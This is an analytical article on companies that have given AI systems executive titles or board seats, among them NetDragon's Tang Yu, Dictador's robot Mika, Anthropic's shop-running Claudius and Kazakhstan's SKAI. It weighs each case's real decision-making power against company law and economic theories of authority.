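# Experiments and publicity cases of AI systems placed in executive roles

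## What it means for an AI system to hold an executive role

A person or system in an executive role makes decisions for an organisation on matters such as money, staff, prices and strategy. Since the 2010s, companies have announced AI systems as chief executives or board members. Since 2025, a few experimenters have also let language models (AI systems that read and write text) run small businesses with real money. Most public information about either practice comes from companies describing their own projects.

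AI systems in executive roles differ in whether they have a title and in what they can decide. NetDragon, a Chinese games and education company, made an AI system named Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. CXOTV News' *NetDragon Appoints its First Virtual CEO* describes Tang Yu as, among other things, a data hub and analytical tool, and NetDragon (2024) still used the title when it reported that Tang Yu had won an award as China's best virtual employee. The title alone does not show whether Tang Yu could commit NetDragon to anything. Claudius, a version of the language model Claude, had no corporate title but ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the trial, which the company ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm. Claudius picked the goods and could change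 the prices customers paid at the checkout, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

A human chief executive usually has a title, a legal office, the power to decide and personal liability together, so people rarely need to distinguish between the four. A company can confer a title in a press release. The legal office comes from statute and the company's own rules, and it carries duties. The power to decide depends in practice on whether staff, banks and suppliers act on the holder's word without checking with anyone else. Liability means exposure to damages, fines or prosecution when a decision goes wrong.

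An AI system can easily have either an executive title or executive power without having the other. In either case, liability stays with people and companies, because a program owns nothing from which to pay damages. A press release is good evidence of a title but poor evidence of power. Better evidence of power would be account permissions, transaction logs or the contracts themselves.

### Formal and real authority

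*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defined two terms that are now standard in economics. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. The paper's examples come from human hierarchies. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate that board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

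The cause, in their model, is information. A principal (an owner or a boss) hires an agent (a subordinate) to look into possible projects. With probability *E* the principal learns what every project would pay, at a cost in time and effort of *g*(*E*). With probability *e* the agent learns the same. An informed principal picks her own favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's favourite, since a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. The agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how well the two sides' interests match. If she keeps the formal right to decide, her expected payoff is:

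*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

The agent's real authority sits in the middle term. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* the agent's choice goes through, although the agent has no right to decide anything. If the principal gives the right away, her payoff becomes:

*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*(*E*)

The agent's choice now stands whenever the agent has one, and the principal's knowledge only fills the gaps.

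Anything that lowers *E* moves real authority down to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole discuss overload, where a principal has too many activities to investigate each one, and urgency, where she has no time to investigate. Both matter for AI systems, which can produce proposals faster than any manager can read them.

Aghion and Tirole's account of motive fits software less well. Human agents search harder for good projects when they expect to get their way, because they gain something from it, such as perks or a better career, and this extra initiative is the main benefit of delegation in the model. A language model has no career to advance, so an owner who hands decisions to one is more likely to be saving her own time. The rubber-stamping result also depends on every serious proposal leaving the principal no worse off than if she did nothing. If one of the proposals would lose money, they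 point out, even an uninformed principal can use her right of approval by withholding it until the agent produces verifiable information that rules out the losing project.

### The four steps of a decision

A decision also has stages, and different people can hold them. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the process into four steps:

- initiation, in which someone generates a proposal for using resources or making a contract;
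- ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries out the approved decision;
- monitoring, in which someone measures the decision-makers' performance and applies rewards.

Fama and Jensen grouped initiation and implementation as decision management because the same people usually do both. They grouped ratification and monitoring as decision control. In a large company, managers handle decision management, while the board of directors keeps decision control at the top, including the power to hire, fire and pay senior managers.

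They argue that when the people who manage decisions do not bear a major share of the financial results, surviving organisations tend to give decision control to other people. When one person both manages and controls decisions, that person usually owns the business as well. The owner of a corner shop can propose, approve, pay for and review her own orders without an outside check, because she loses her own money on a bad one.

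An AI that manages a very small shop may hold all the knowledge about its stock and customers, which in Fama and Jensen's account is a reason to let one agent both manage and control decisions. But the AI bears none of the losses, which is a reason to keep control elsewhere. Fama and Jensen predicted that small nonprofit organisations, whose managers also do not own the results, would keep management and control separate despite their size. By the same reasoning, a shop run by an AI needs an outside check that an owner-run shop of the same size does not.

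### Five questions and one stock order

Together the two theories yield five questions about any AI system in an executive role: who proposes decisions, who approves them, who controls the money, who can overrule decisions, and who is legally responsible for them. The first two correspond to initiation and ratification. The third corresponds to implementation, which in a business mostly involves spending. The fourth covers monitoring and the power to reverse a decision that has already taken effect. The fifth is separate because the party with authority can be different from the party that is liable.

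In a hypothetical shop that is running low on sparkling water, an AI system concludes that the shop should order 40 cases at $12 each, or $480. The system might only be able to recommend the order, or it might be able to place the order itself from an account with a $500 limit per order, with a supplier that charges a 15 per cent fee on cancelled orders.

| Question | The AI recommends | The AI buys |
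|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | The AI | The AI |
| Who approves? | The manager, order by order | Nobody for this order; the owner set the $500 limit beforehand |
| Who controls the money? | The manager, who holds the company card | The AI up to $500 per order; the owner above that |
| Who can overrule? | The manager, by refusing, at no cost | The owner, afterwards, for a $72 fee |
| Who answers in law? | The company and the people responsible for it | The company and the people responsible for it |

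A press release could say that AI runs the purchasing both at a shop where the AI places orders itself and at one where a person approves each order. Only the first shop has given the AI delegated authority, meaning that it can make certain decisions that take effect without a human approving each one. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later at a cost. If cancelling an order costs $72, an owner who finds it in the log the next morning will cancel only if she expects to lose more than that by keeping it, so she will leave smaller mistakes uncorrected.

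The manager's right to approve orders may be worth less than it seems. Suppose she studies one proposal in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the AI finds a worthwhile order nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). The best possible order would earn $100, and the AI's choice earns $80 on average (*α* = 0.8). In Aghion and Tirole's formulas, leaving aside the cost of her time, the shop earns $74.80 per order if she keeps the right of approval and $73 if she gives it up, so the right is worth $1.80. If she studied every proposal, the figures would be $100 and $82, and the right would be worth $18. The right is worth little in the first case because it changes the outcome only when she has studied the proposal and the AI has found a worthwhile order, which happens 9 per cent of the time. In another 81 per cent of cases, she approves the AI's choice without having studied it.

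A human signature on every order is weak evidence that a human is deciding. It helps to know how many proposals the signer received, how long she spent on them and how often she rejected one.

### Who may be a director or an officer

Company law treats directors, who sit on the board, differently from officers, who run the business day to day. A chief executive is normally an officer and often also a director.

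Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(b) of the *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. An AI system therefore cannot be a director, and neither can another company. Board committees consist of directors, so an AI system cannot serve on them either.

Section 142, on officers, is looser. A corporation's bylaws or a board resolution determine its officers and their titles and duties, and the section does not expressly require officers to be natural persons. A board could pass a resolution that appoints a program as chief executive without contradicting the section's express words. Some of the wording does imply a human holder, since it provides for an officer's death and resignation and allows "the same person" to hold several offices. The corporation also needs officers who can sign instruments and stock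 certificates, and one who records the proceedings of meetings. The text does not settle whether an officer has to be a person, though a court might well conclude so.

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law puts the business under the board's direction, whatever title the board gives its software, unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees, board committees or any other person the company chose with reasonable care for their expertise. An AI system's advice does not clearly fit that list, so directors who simply follow it may have less protection than directors who follow a human adviser.

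Section 456 of Hong Kong's *Companies Ordinance*, in the official text of February 2019, forbids public companies, companies limited by guarantee and private companies in a listed group from appointing a body corporate (a company or similar legal entity) as a director, and any such appointment is void. Other private companies may have corporate directors, but section 457 requires at least one director who is a natural person. A company that ignores the registrar's direction to appoint one faces a fine of HK$100,000 plus HK$2,000 for each further day, according to the Companies Registry's *Corporate Directorship* guidance. A director must also be at least 18. The Ordinance does not mention AI systems, but software is neither a natural person nor a body corporate, so it cannot be a director.

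Under Hong Kong law, officers include directors, managers and company secretaries, according to the 2014 text of the Ordinance in the World Intellectual Property Organization's legal database. The Ordinance defines a manager as a person who performs managerial functions under the directors' immediate authority. Its general definitions have no separate entry for chief executives, but one without a board seat would most naturally count as a manager. Managers, unlike directors, need not be natural persons, though on an ordinary reading the word "person" still excludes a program. An officer who authorises, permits or takes part in a breach is a "responsible person", and under many sections of the Ordinance commits an offence. Directors who let software break such a rule could not name the software as the offender.

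Mainland China's Company Law sets the same capacity requirement for directors and senior managers. Article 178 of the version in force since July 2024 bars anyone without full capacity for civil conduct, the legal ability to act on one's own behalf, from serving as a director, supervisor or senior manager. Senior managers include the general manager, the nearest equivalent to a chief executive. The article was written with children and incapacitated adults in mind, but it appears to cover programs too, since they have no civil capacity. A company can still give a program a title such as "rotating CEO", because the title alone does not make the holder a manager under the statute.

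### How a language-model agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it also take actions.

In the shop where the AI does the buying, the loop would start with a program sending the model its instructions, a list of the available tools and the latest sales figures. The model produces a request in a fixed format, for example to look up the supplier's price for sparkling water. The program looks up the price and adds it to the text. The model then uses the longer text to produce another request, this time to order 40 cases. The program places the order and adds the confirmation to the text, and the cycle starts again.

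The model can use the bank account only through ordinary software, and whoever writes that software decides which requests go through. If a $500 spending limit is part of the payment program, an order for $600 fails whatever the model writes. A limit that appears only in the model's instructions holds only as long as the model follows it. The tools are therefore a better guide to who controls the money than the job description.

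A model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, set out its role and goal. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes part of Claudius's system prompt, which described the model as the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task of making a profit. The word "owner" shaped the text the model produced but gave it no property. The model's power over the shop came from tools, such as one for changing prices.

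A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at one time. This text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and model providers charge by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A shop that trades for weeks can produce more emails, orders and chat messages than fit in the window, and rereading all of them at every step would be expensive. Developers therefore cut or summarise older material and give the agent a tool for writing notes to a file and reading them later, though a false note can mislead the agent for days. Running the shop does not normally change the model itself, so an agent that promised a discount on Monday can lose track of it by Friday if it never made a note or never reopened the right one.

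Scaffolding is the tools, memory, prompts and procedures around a model. It makes an AI manager harder to judge, because a shop can lose money through the model's poor judgement or because nobody gave the model a usable record of its costs. Anthropic blamed the scaffolding for a good part of Claudius's trouble. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* reports that the company believed more structured prompts and easier tools would prevent many of the mistakes. This was a developer's forecast about its own model, and testing it would mean running the same model again with better tools.

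## NetDragon's Tang Yu and Dictador's Mika, appointed as chief executives

Two companies announced AI chief executives about five weeks apart in August and September 2022. NetDragon gave the title to Tang Yu, a software system that appears to staff and the public as an animated woman. Dictador, a luxury rum brand, gave it to Mika, a humanoid robot. Both announcements came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so at the time neither system was likely to be a language-model agent of the kind that later ran shops.

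### NetDragon's announcement

NetDragon announced on 25 August 2022 that Tang Yu was the new "Rotating CEO" of Fujian NetDragon Websoft. According to Meta-Guide, a secondary reference site, the title applied only to this subsidiary. Tang Yu received no post at the Hong Kong-listed parent company, NetDragon Websoft Holdings.

Tang Yu's duties were modest for a chief executive. According to *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed firm* (Cheng, 2022), the company said Tang Yu would streamline workflow, improve the quality and speed of work, and make risk management more effective. It would also be a real-time data hub and analytical tool to support rational decisions in daily operations, which means somebody else would make those decisions. Superpixel, which summarised NetDragon's Chinese announcement, describes the job as managing corporate affairs and executing strategic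 decisions. In Fama and Jensen's terms, executing a decision is implementation, and that wording doesn't give Tang Yu the power to choose the strategy.

A rotating chief executive is normally one of several executives who take turns in the post, but as of April 2026, Meta-Guide knew of no removal, resignation or change of title for Tang Yu. According to Superpixel, NetDragon said in 2022 that the system had been a vice president since 2017, but when the company announced Tang Yu's award in 2024, it gave the year as 2018.

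Press reports exaggerated Tang Yu's role. Cheng's article calls Tang Yu the rotating CEO of the listed parent. Editorji's *Gaming company appoints AI bot as CEO* describes an AI chatbot with a chief executive's typical duties, including "making executive decisions". CNN Türk's *Fiziksel bedeni olmayacak* said the robot was in charge of the company's entire operation and called NetDragon a 10-billion-dollar company. NetDragon had about 541 million shares trading at around HK$15 each, so it was worth about HK$8 billion, or roughly US$1 billion.

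Financial databases can repeat the same claim in a more official format. Zonebourse's *Yu Tang*, a profile page like those the site keeps for human executives, lists "Yu Tang" as chief executive of Fujian NetDragon since 2022. A reader checking the press release there would find it confirmed, although the entry shows only that a title exists.

### Approvals, warnings and staff evaluation

According to NetDragon's 2024 account, Tang Yu leads a team of "AI employees" that handles document approvals, tracks projects, evaluates staff performance and trains staff in the company's systems and culture. Meta-Guide names two other members of the team, an assistant called Tang Xiaoqing and a project manager called Tang Sheng. NetDragon has published figures for the team's output at three different times.

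| Work of the AI team | At the appointment, August 2022 | December 2022 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals and pending matters | Over 300,000 | Over 300,000 | Over 300,000 |
| Reminders and warnings | Nearly 500,000 | Nearly 500,000 | Nearly 500,000 |
| Rewards and penalties for staff | 1,288 | About 1,300 | Not given |
| Training | Over 40,000 a year | Not given | Over 40,000 a year |

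The August 2022 column comes from Meta-Guide, the December column from Cheng and the last one from NetDragon's award announcement. All the numbers originally come from NetDragon, and no outside body has confirmed them. The totals for approvals and warnings did not change in 20 months. If Meta-Guide's dates are right, these totals include work the system did before it became chief executive, so they are not evidence of what the new title changed.

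NetDragon wrote in 2024 that Tang Yu and the team mentor over 40,000 colleagues a year, but the whole group had 5,135 employees at the end of 2022. Meta-Guide gives the same figure in "person-times", a Chinese way of counting in which an employee who takes eight courses counts eight times. On that reading, 40,000 is about eight short training sessions per employee per year, which is believable for an automated training system.

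The number of approvals also looks ordinary when spread over the workforce. If the count began when Tang Yu started at the company in September 2017, 300,000 forms in five years is 60,000 a year, or about one per employee per month. Employees of any large company file that many forms for leave, expenses and equipment. Cheng reports that the AI team manages 90 per cent of NetDragon's leave review.

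Software can approve leave with a few fixed rules. When an employee asks for three days off, for example, the program checks whether she has three days left and whether too many of her colleagues are away at the same time. It approves the request if both checks pass and otherwise sends it to her manager. If NetDragon's system works like this, Tang Yu has delegated authority, but only as much as a clerk would have. To tell whether it has more, one would need to know which kinds of form the system can approve, how many it has refused, and how often a manager has reversed its decisions.

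The rewards and penalties matter more to the people who receive them, because a mark against an employee can affect her pay or her job. A system that issued such marks by itself would have real power over staff. NetDragon says the AI team "completed" about 1,300 rewards and penalties, which could mean that software decided each case or that it processed the paperwork after a manager decided.

Yu Le, the head of NetDragon's digital human programme, gave Cheng an example that points towards the second reading. When the data show that an employee is working longer hours or performing less well, the system talks to the employee and sends a report to the employee's leaders, who are human and presumably decide what to do next. Yu also said that many employees are more willing to voice demands and suggestions to the digital CEO than they otherwise would be. That may be true, but he runs the programme,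 and employees may feel they have to speak well of it.

In December 2022, less than four months after the appointment, Yu said that Tang Yu still needed to accumulate data for a long time before it could develop independent learning and decision-making abilities. This statement deserves more weight than the company's other claims because Yu had an incentive to say the opposite.

### Checking the appointment against company filings

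NetDragon is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it must publish annual reports that name its directors and senior managers. These reports are a better check on Tang Yu's appointment than the company's press releases.

NetDragon's *Annual Report 2022*, which covers the year of the appointment, does not include Tang Yu among the directors or senior managers. It lists Liu Luyuan as chief executive officer, a post he had held since 2007, and describes him as in charge of overall management. It also lists eight people as senior managers, with their ages, degrees and careers. NetDragon's *Annual Report* for 2023 again lists Liu Luyuan as chief executive, as does its *Annual Report* (2025), which covers 2024 and names six human senior managers.

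These reports cover the whole group, but the 2022 report includes people who run subsidiaries. It lists Vin Riera as chief executive of Promethean, the group's classroom-display business, and Simon Leung as chairman and chief executive of Fujian Huayu, an education subsidiary. Tang Yu's post is also at a subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon, and a chief executive there with comparable powers would belong in the same list.

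The reports also name the human at the head of Fujian NetDragon, the subsidiary that Tang Yu supposedly leads. In 2022 this was Zheng Hui, its chairman and legal representative. A Chinese company's legal representative is the person who acts for it in law and whose signature binds it. By the 2024 report, Zheng Yicheng held both positions. NetDragon's *Management Team* web page, still online in May 2026, calls him "Chief Executive Director" of Fujian NetDragon and does not include Tang Yu. The English title may be a loose translation, since the Chinese text of the 2024 report uses the ordinary word for chairman.

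Some details in the reports give a better indication of who makes decisions. According to both the 2022 and 2024 reports, Wang Song, the chief product officer, is responsible for major strategic recommendations and major decisions, and management has assigned a team to handle credit limits and approvals. The 2024 report names the founder and chairman, Liu Dejian, in a passage on the people the business depends on. A company that relied on an AI system to run its main subsidiary would have to consider whether a failure of that system was a risk to shareholders.

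NetDragon does not count Tang Yu as one of its senior managers in its annual reports, for which its directors are accountable. This does not prove that Tang Yu has no authority, because an annual report would not mention software that approves leave requests, however many it approved. Stronger evidence would come from records of Fujian NetDragon itself, such as its entry in China's company register, its articles of association and the list of people who can authorise a bank transfer.

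Tang Yu still holds the title in public. *China's NetDragon bets on AI to reshape global education with '3E' model* (Cheng, 2025) shows NetDragon's "rotating CEO" as a hologram at an exhibition. By then the company had connected the figure to a large conversational model, and it could talk with people in real time. Tang Yu has gained this ability since 2022, but it is a presenter's skill and has little to do with approving forms. When NetDragon (2026) announced its 2025 results in March, the comment on the company's strategy came from Liu Dejian.

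### The claim that the share price rose

A popular claim about Tang Yu is that the appointment raised NetDragon's share price. Meta-Guide says the publicity contributed to a noticeable short-term boost. It gives unsourced share prices of HK$14 to HK$16 around the announcement, about HK$16 in March 2023, a peak of about HK$23 later that year, and HK$8 to HK$10 by April 2026. The site is not fully reliable on NetDragon, since it names Xiong Li as the parent's chief executive, while the annual reports name Liu Luyuan. Even if the prices are right, they do not support the claim very well, because a move from the HK$14–16 range to HK$16 in about seven months is at most a small rise.

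Other events in the same period could also have raised NetDragon's share price. In August 2022, the month of the appointment, the company declared a special dividend of HK$0.50 per share, more than 3 per cent of a HK$15 share price. That alone could produce a jump. ChatGPT came out three months later and raised the share prices of many companies connected to AI. In 2023, NetDragon's gaming revenue recovered to a record RMB3.8 billion, and its dividends for the year came to HK$1.80 per share. That December, it listed its overseas education business in New York through a merger that valued the combined company at US$800 million.

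The standard way to separate one cause from the others is an event study. An analyst takes daily data from before the announcement and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

*R* = *α* + *βM*

Here *R* is the share's return on a given day, *M* is the market's return, and *α* and *β* are constants the analyst fits to the data. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return this formula predicts.

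Suppose, with invented numbers, that NetDragon's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement while the market rose 3 per cent, and that *α* is 0 and *β* is 1.2. The formula predicts a rise of 3.6 per cent, so the abnormal return is 1.4 per cent. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent on an ordinary day, 1.4 per cent is well within normal daily variation.

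The problem is worse over longer periods, because the noise grows with roughly the square root of the number of days. With the same daily standard deviation of 2.5 per cent, the standard deviation over the roughly 140 trading days from late August to late March would be 2.5 × √140, or about 30 per cent. A rise from HK$15 to HK$16 is only 7 per cent. An effect of Tang Yu's appointment would have to be very large to be visible over those seven months.

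To support the claim that Tang Yu's appointment raised NetDragon's share price, someone would need daily prices for the few days around 25 August 2022, a comparison with the market and with other Hong Kong-listed games companies, and the exact date of the dividend announcement. If investors learned of the dividend and the appointment on the same day, even a clear jump would not show which of them caused it. The shares later fell from HK$23 to HK$9 while Tang Yu held the same title, and people who credit the appointment for the higher price rarely blame it for the fall.

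### Dictador's announcement of Mika

Dictador makes rum and coffee in Colombia but announced Mika's appointment from Mikołów, Poland, so some press reports call it a Colombian company and others a Polish one. *Dictador Hired the First-Ever AI Robot as a CEO* (McQuarrie, 2022) covered the appointment on 27 September 2022. According to Foodservice and Hospitality's *Dictador Hires World's First Robot CEO*, Mika would be the "official face" of Dictador and a board member responsible for the Arthouse Spirits DAO and for communication with its community.

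A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members hold assets together and vote on their use through a blockchain. Dictador valued this DAO's treasury of old and rare rums at more than US$50 million. The announcement doesn't establish that Mika controlled the treasury. A DAO's assets are supposed to be under its members' control, and being "responsible for" a project is not the same as having the power to sell its property. The only specific activity in the announcement is communication.

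Mika came from Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that built Sophia, a humanoid robot known from television and conferences. Dictador described Mika as a more advanced version of Sophia. According to Fox Business' *'Mika' becomes world's first AI human-like robot CEO*, Mika was a research project between the two companies, and Dictador customised the robot to represent the company and its values. As partners in the project, both companies stood to gain from the attention.

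A second and larger wave of coverage came more than a year later. NDTV's *Meet 'Mika', The World's First Ever AI Humanoid Robot CEO* (2023) reported in November that a company had "recently" hired a robot chief executive, while TheBlaze's *Spirits company unveils world's first AI humanoid robot CEO* gave the original date of September 2022. The 2022 announcement had made Mika responsible for one project, but NDTV's article, citing the company, described a broader role as a board member who "steers operations" on Dictador's behalf.

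The robot's reported tasks were narrower. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot CEO Takes the Lead at Rum Company* mentions identifying potential clients and selecting artists to design bottle labels. It calls Mika an "experimental CEO", and element14, an engineering community site, calls it a "symbolic" one. Both tasks could involve real work. Dictador sells expensive bottles to collectors, so the choice of artist affects what a bottle is worth. But a list of possible clients or artists is a proposal, and somebody still has to negotiate with them, sign a contract and pay.

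The Teenager Today's *Meet Mika* reports that human executives still make the major decisions at Dictador and that Mika cannot dismiss employees. The Teenager Today is a small magazine for young readers and a weak source for such an important point, but its report fits the other evidence. NDTV quotes a company statement that calls the appointment a "revolutionary and bold" decision by Dictador's board, and a board that can appoint a chief executive can normally remove one.

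### What a robot's interview answers can show

Mika gave interviews, and people cite its answers as evidence. The Teenager Today quotes the robot as saying that it is "always on 24/7, ready to make executive decisions", but the same article states that human executives make the major decisions. The second statement is more credible because the first is only a sentence that a machine produced.

A robot can come to say such a sentence in at least three ways. Someone may have written it beforehand, an operator may have typed it during the interview, or a language model may have generated it from the question and instructions describing the robot as a chief executive. A viewer cannot tell which of these happened. In the third case, the answer mostly reflects the instructions, as with the word "owner" in Claudius's system prompt.

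The interviews show that the robot can take part in a conversation, at least under the conditions its makers arranged, and they show how Dictador wanted the public to see the appointment. They don't establish whether the robot has access to any company system. A better test would be a dated list of the clients Mika identified, with a record of which ones Dictador then contacted and who made that decision. An interviewer could also ask the human executives to name a decision of Mika's that they disagreed with but carried out anyway.

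The same caution applies to the public letter that NetDragon released in Tang Yu's name in 2022, which is a company statement written in the first person. According to Superpixel, the letter said the appointment showed NetDragon's resolve to build a better "metaverse organisation" and promised more efficiency through AI management.

### Workflow software and a spokesperson

The five questions give different results for the two systems, although both have the same title.

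| Question | Tang Yu | Mika |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Mostly staff, who file forms; the system sends warnings and reports | The robot suggests clients and artists |
| Who approves? | The system for much of the leave; for other forms, unclear | Human executives for major decisions; unclear for label artists |
| Who controls the money? | Human managers, as far as the annual reports show | No sign that the robot can spend any |
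| Who can overrule? | Human managers and the board | Human executives and the board |
| Who answers in law? | The company, its directors and its legal representative | The company and its human directors |

Tang Yu is probably workflow software with a persona. The software, which existed before the animated figure became a chief executive, seems to process real forms every day. If NetDragon removed the name and the face, the software would still approve employees' leave requests. Mika is closer to a spokesperson. Without the face and voice, little would remain of what Dictador announced except some help with finding clients and artists.

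The persona may still affect how staff behave at NetDragon. They could respond faster to a reminder about a late task when it comes from the "CEO" than when it comes from the forms system. The title would then increase the software's real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, without changing what the software can do. NetDragon could measure this effect by sending half of its reminders under Tang Yu's name and half without a name, and comparing how quickly staff respond.

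Giving software the title of chief executive can also confuse employees. One who receives a penalty from it may not know which human to complain to, or may assume that no human ranks higher, though in practice her own manager can probably reverse the penalty.

### The case that the appointments were commitments

The best defence of the two appointments is that they publicly committed the companies to using AI, even if the systems themselves had little power. Liu Dejian, NetDragon's chairman, said in 2022 that appointing Tang Yu represented a commitment to using AI to transform how the company operates. On this view, making the commitment in public and under his own name made it embarrassing for NetDragon to ignore AI once the press coverage ended. It also showed every manager in the company what kind of proposal he wanted to see.

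NetDragon kept expanding its use of AI. According to its 2023 annual report, the share of its game-art tasks that used AI rose from 14 per cent in the first quarter to 58 per cent in the fourth. In its 2024 report, the company also described AI tools in programming, planning, testing and customer service, and credited its AI strategy with helping to cut staff costs in continuing businesses by almost RMB100 million, excluding share-based pay and severance. *网龙（777.HK）* (2026), a research note from the broker SPDB International (浦银国际), reports, citing NetDragon's results call, that the company had more than 200 "AI employees" and that AI did 25 per cent of the work on its games. The company aimed to raise that share to 50 per cent in 2026.

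In 2022 Liu had also promised a "metaverse-based working community", a vague phrase that the 2024 report makes somewhat more concrete. More than 1,200 individuals and teams from outside the company completed over 10,000 orders for NetDragon that year through an online system. Employees could pick tasks from a shared pool instead of waiting for a manager to assign them.

Most of this is AI in production, but the promise was about management. The 2024 report deals with management in its section on human resources, where NetDragon was still exploring "AI pre-execution, AI pre-evaluation and AI pre-decision" two years after the appointment. The section describes dashboards of staff data, software that matches people to tasks, and a tool that prices each task so that pay can follow the work done. These are serious changes to how a company manages people, and the best evidence that the commitment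 was real. The prefix "pre" suggests that the AI prepares each step and a person completes it, and NetDragon says the purpose is to give management data for its decisions.

It is harder to show that the appointment caused any of this. The 2024 report lists GPT-4, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek among the models that NetDragon uses, and any games company could have adopted them without an AI chief executive. The chairman does not credit Tang Yu in his statement in that report. Perhaps Liu made the appointment and bought the tools out of the same enthusiasm for AI. The figures for savings and for AI's share of the work come from NetDragon itself, and its operating profit fell 9 per cent in 2024 despite the savings. The company reported a 48 per cent rise in operating profit for the second half of 2025, which it attributed to cost optimisation.

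Dictador's case is weaker, because its own explanation was mostly about its image. Dictador wrote on its website, as quoted by Face2Face Africa, that the move "underlines the brand's passion for new technology". That is a commitment to being seen with new technology, which Dictador can meet by having a robot give interviews. To show a commitment to AI in management, it would need evidence that Mika's suggestions changed which clients it approached or which artists it hired, and that it kept using them after the publicity ended.

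## AI systems given seats on company boards

Companies have announced board seats or votes for at least four AI systems: VITAL at a Hong Kong venture capital firm in 2014, Alicia T. at the Nordic IT company Tieto in 2016, Aiden Insight at an Abu Dhabi conglomerate in 2024 and SKAI at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund in 2025. These claims are easier to check than claims that an AI system is a chief executive, because boards decide by counting votes, while the title of chief executive can cover very different roles, as the cases of Tang Yu and Mika showed.

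### Tool, observer and voting director

An analytical tool helps directors prepare for a decision. They might give it the board papers and ask for a list of risks, and they can ignore what it produces.

An observer attends board meetings, receives the papers and may speak, but cannot vote. Investors often ask for an observer seat at companies they have funded. An observer does not count towards the quorum, which is the minimum number of directors who must take part for a decision to be valid.

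A voting director counts towards the quorum and shares legal responsibility for the board's decisions. Where the law requires directors to be natural persons, software cannot hold this position, even if a company announces that it does.

Press reports often confuse the different roles AI systems have on boards. The Free Press Journal's headline, *IHC Abu Dhabi Appoints First AI-Powered Board Member In The GCC* (2024), refers to a board member, but the article describes an observer. Specialists make the same mistake. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) calls both Aiden Insight and VITAL board members, although only the firm that used VITAL claimed that its system had a vote.

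| System | The company's description | Position |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | "Equal member" of the board | Voting director by the firm's account; a tool in law |
| Alicia T. | Member of a business unit's leadership team, able to vote | No board seat; a tool for managers |
| Aiden Insight | Non-voting board observer | Observer |
| SKAI | Digital independent board member with voting rights | Voting director by the fund's account; not a valid director, according to the financial regulator |

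### Aiden Insight and Alicia T.

International Holding Company (IHC), a large listed conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, announced a board seat for an AI system called Aiden Insight on 26 February 2024. IHC (2024) said the AI company G42 developed the system with Microsoft. The Abu Dhabi Media Office described the seat as a new "non-voting board observer position". According to IHC, Aiden attended its first board meeting on 6 May.

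An observer can still influence a company. In November 2024, IHC reported that Aiden had recommended prioritizing receivables, the money that customers owe, and using AI in more departments. IHC's chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, said in a later company release that executives had implemented Aiden's recommendations. If they did so because the recommendations came from Aiden, the system has some real authority even though it has no formal authority.

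The examples are too ordinary to show that Aiden influenced IHC's decisions. Any finance director might advise collecting debts sooner, and IHC's executives may have planned to do it anyway. A recommendation that they first opposed and later carried out would be better evidence. The November release also mentioned a 49.4 per cent rise in revenue over nine months, but that period began about four months before Aiden's first meeting. IHC launched a second version in 2025. According to a release on Zawya, a business news site, it recommended discipline in allocating capital and vigilance about risk, advice that few boards would reject.

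Tieto put the AI system Alicia T. on the leadership team managing its new unit for data-driven businesses, not on the board, which oversees the whole company. FinTech Futures' *Alicia key to Tieto's AI leadership team* reported that the system could vote, but that Tieto called it a basic construction. In Finextra's *Tieto appoints bot to leadership team*, Taneli Tikka, who led the unit's work on new ideas, said that Tieto wanted to use machine learning and see how the project developed. Both articles cover the announcement, so they show what Tieto planned, not whether the system ever voted.

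Company law barely regulates votes in the meetings of a unit within a company. The head of the unit can let software vote on the unit's plans and can normally disregard the result.

### SKAI's record on the board

Samruk-Kazyna is the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in major companies. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI, an AI system, as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses the board's decisions since 2008, regulations and other documents.

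The first board meeting with SKAI took place in October 2025. According to an account published by Kazakhstan's Prime Minister, SKAI provided figures on the fund's purchases from domestic producers, which had risen 75 per cent in a year to 721 billion tenge. The account does not describe any vote.

One of the 2024 figures looks wrong, because 414 contracts with 516 producers would mean fewer contracts than suppliers. The 2025 figures were 7,227 contracts with 497 producers. Either the counting method changed between the two years or someone made a mistake, perhaps in writing the press release.

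SKAI later began voting at board meetings. In BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), Ablaikhan Ospanov, Samruk-Kazyna's managing director for digitalisation, said that SKAI had taken part in six meetings. Each had three to seven items, and SKAI produced a conclusion on each item and voted accordingly. It voted in favour of practically everything, as did the other directors. The fund's 2025 annual report, in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, also records SKAI at six of a possible seven meetings.

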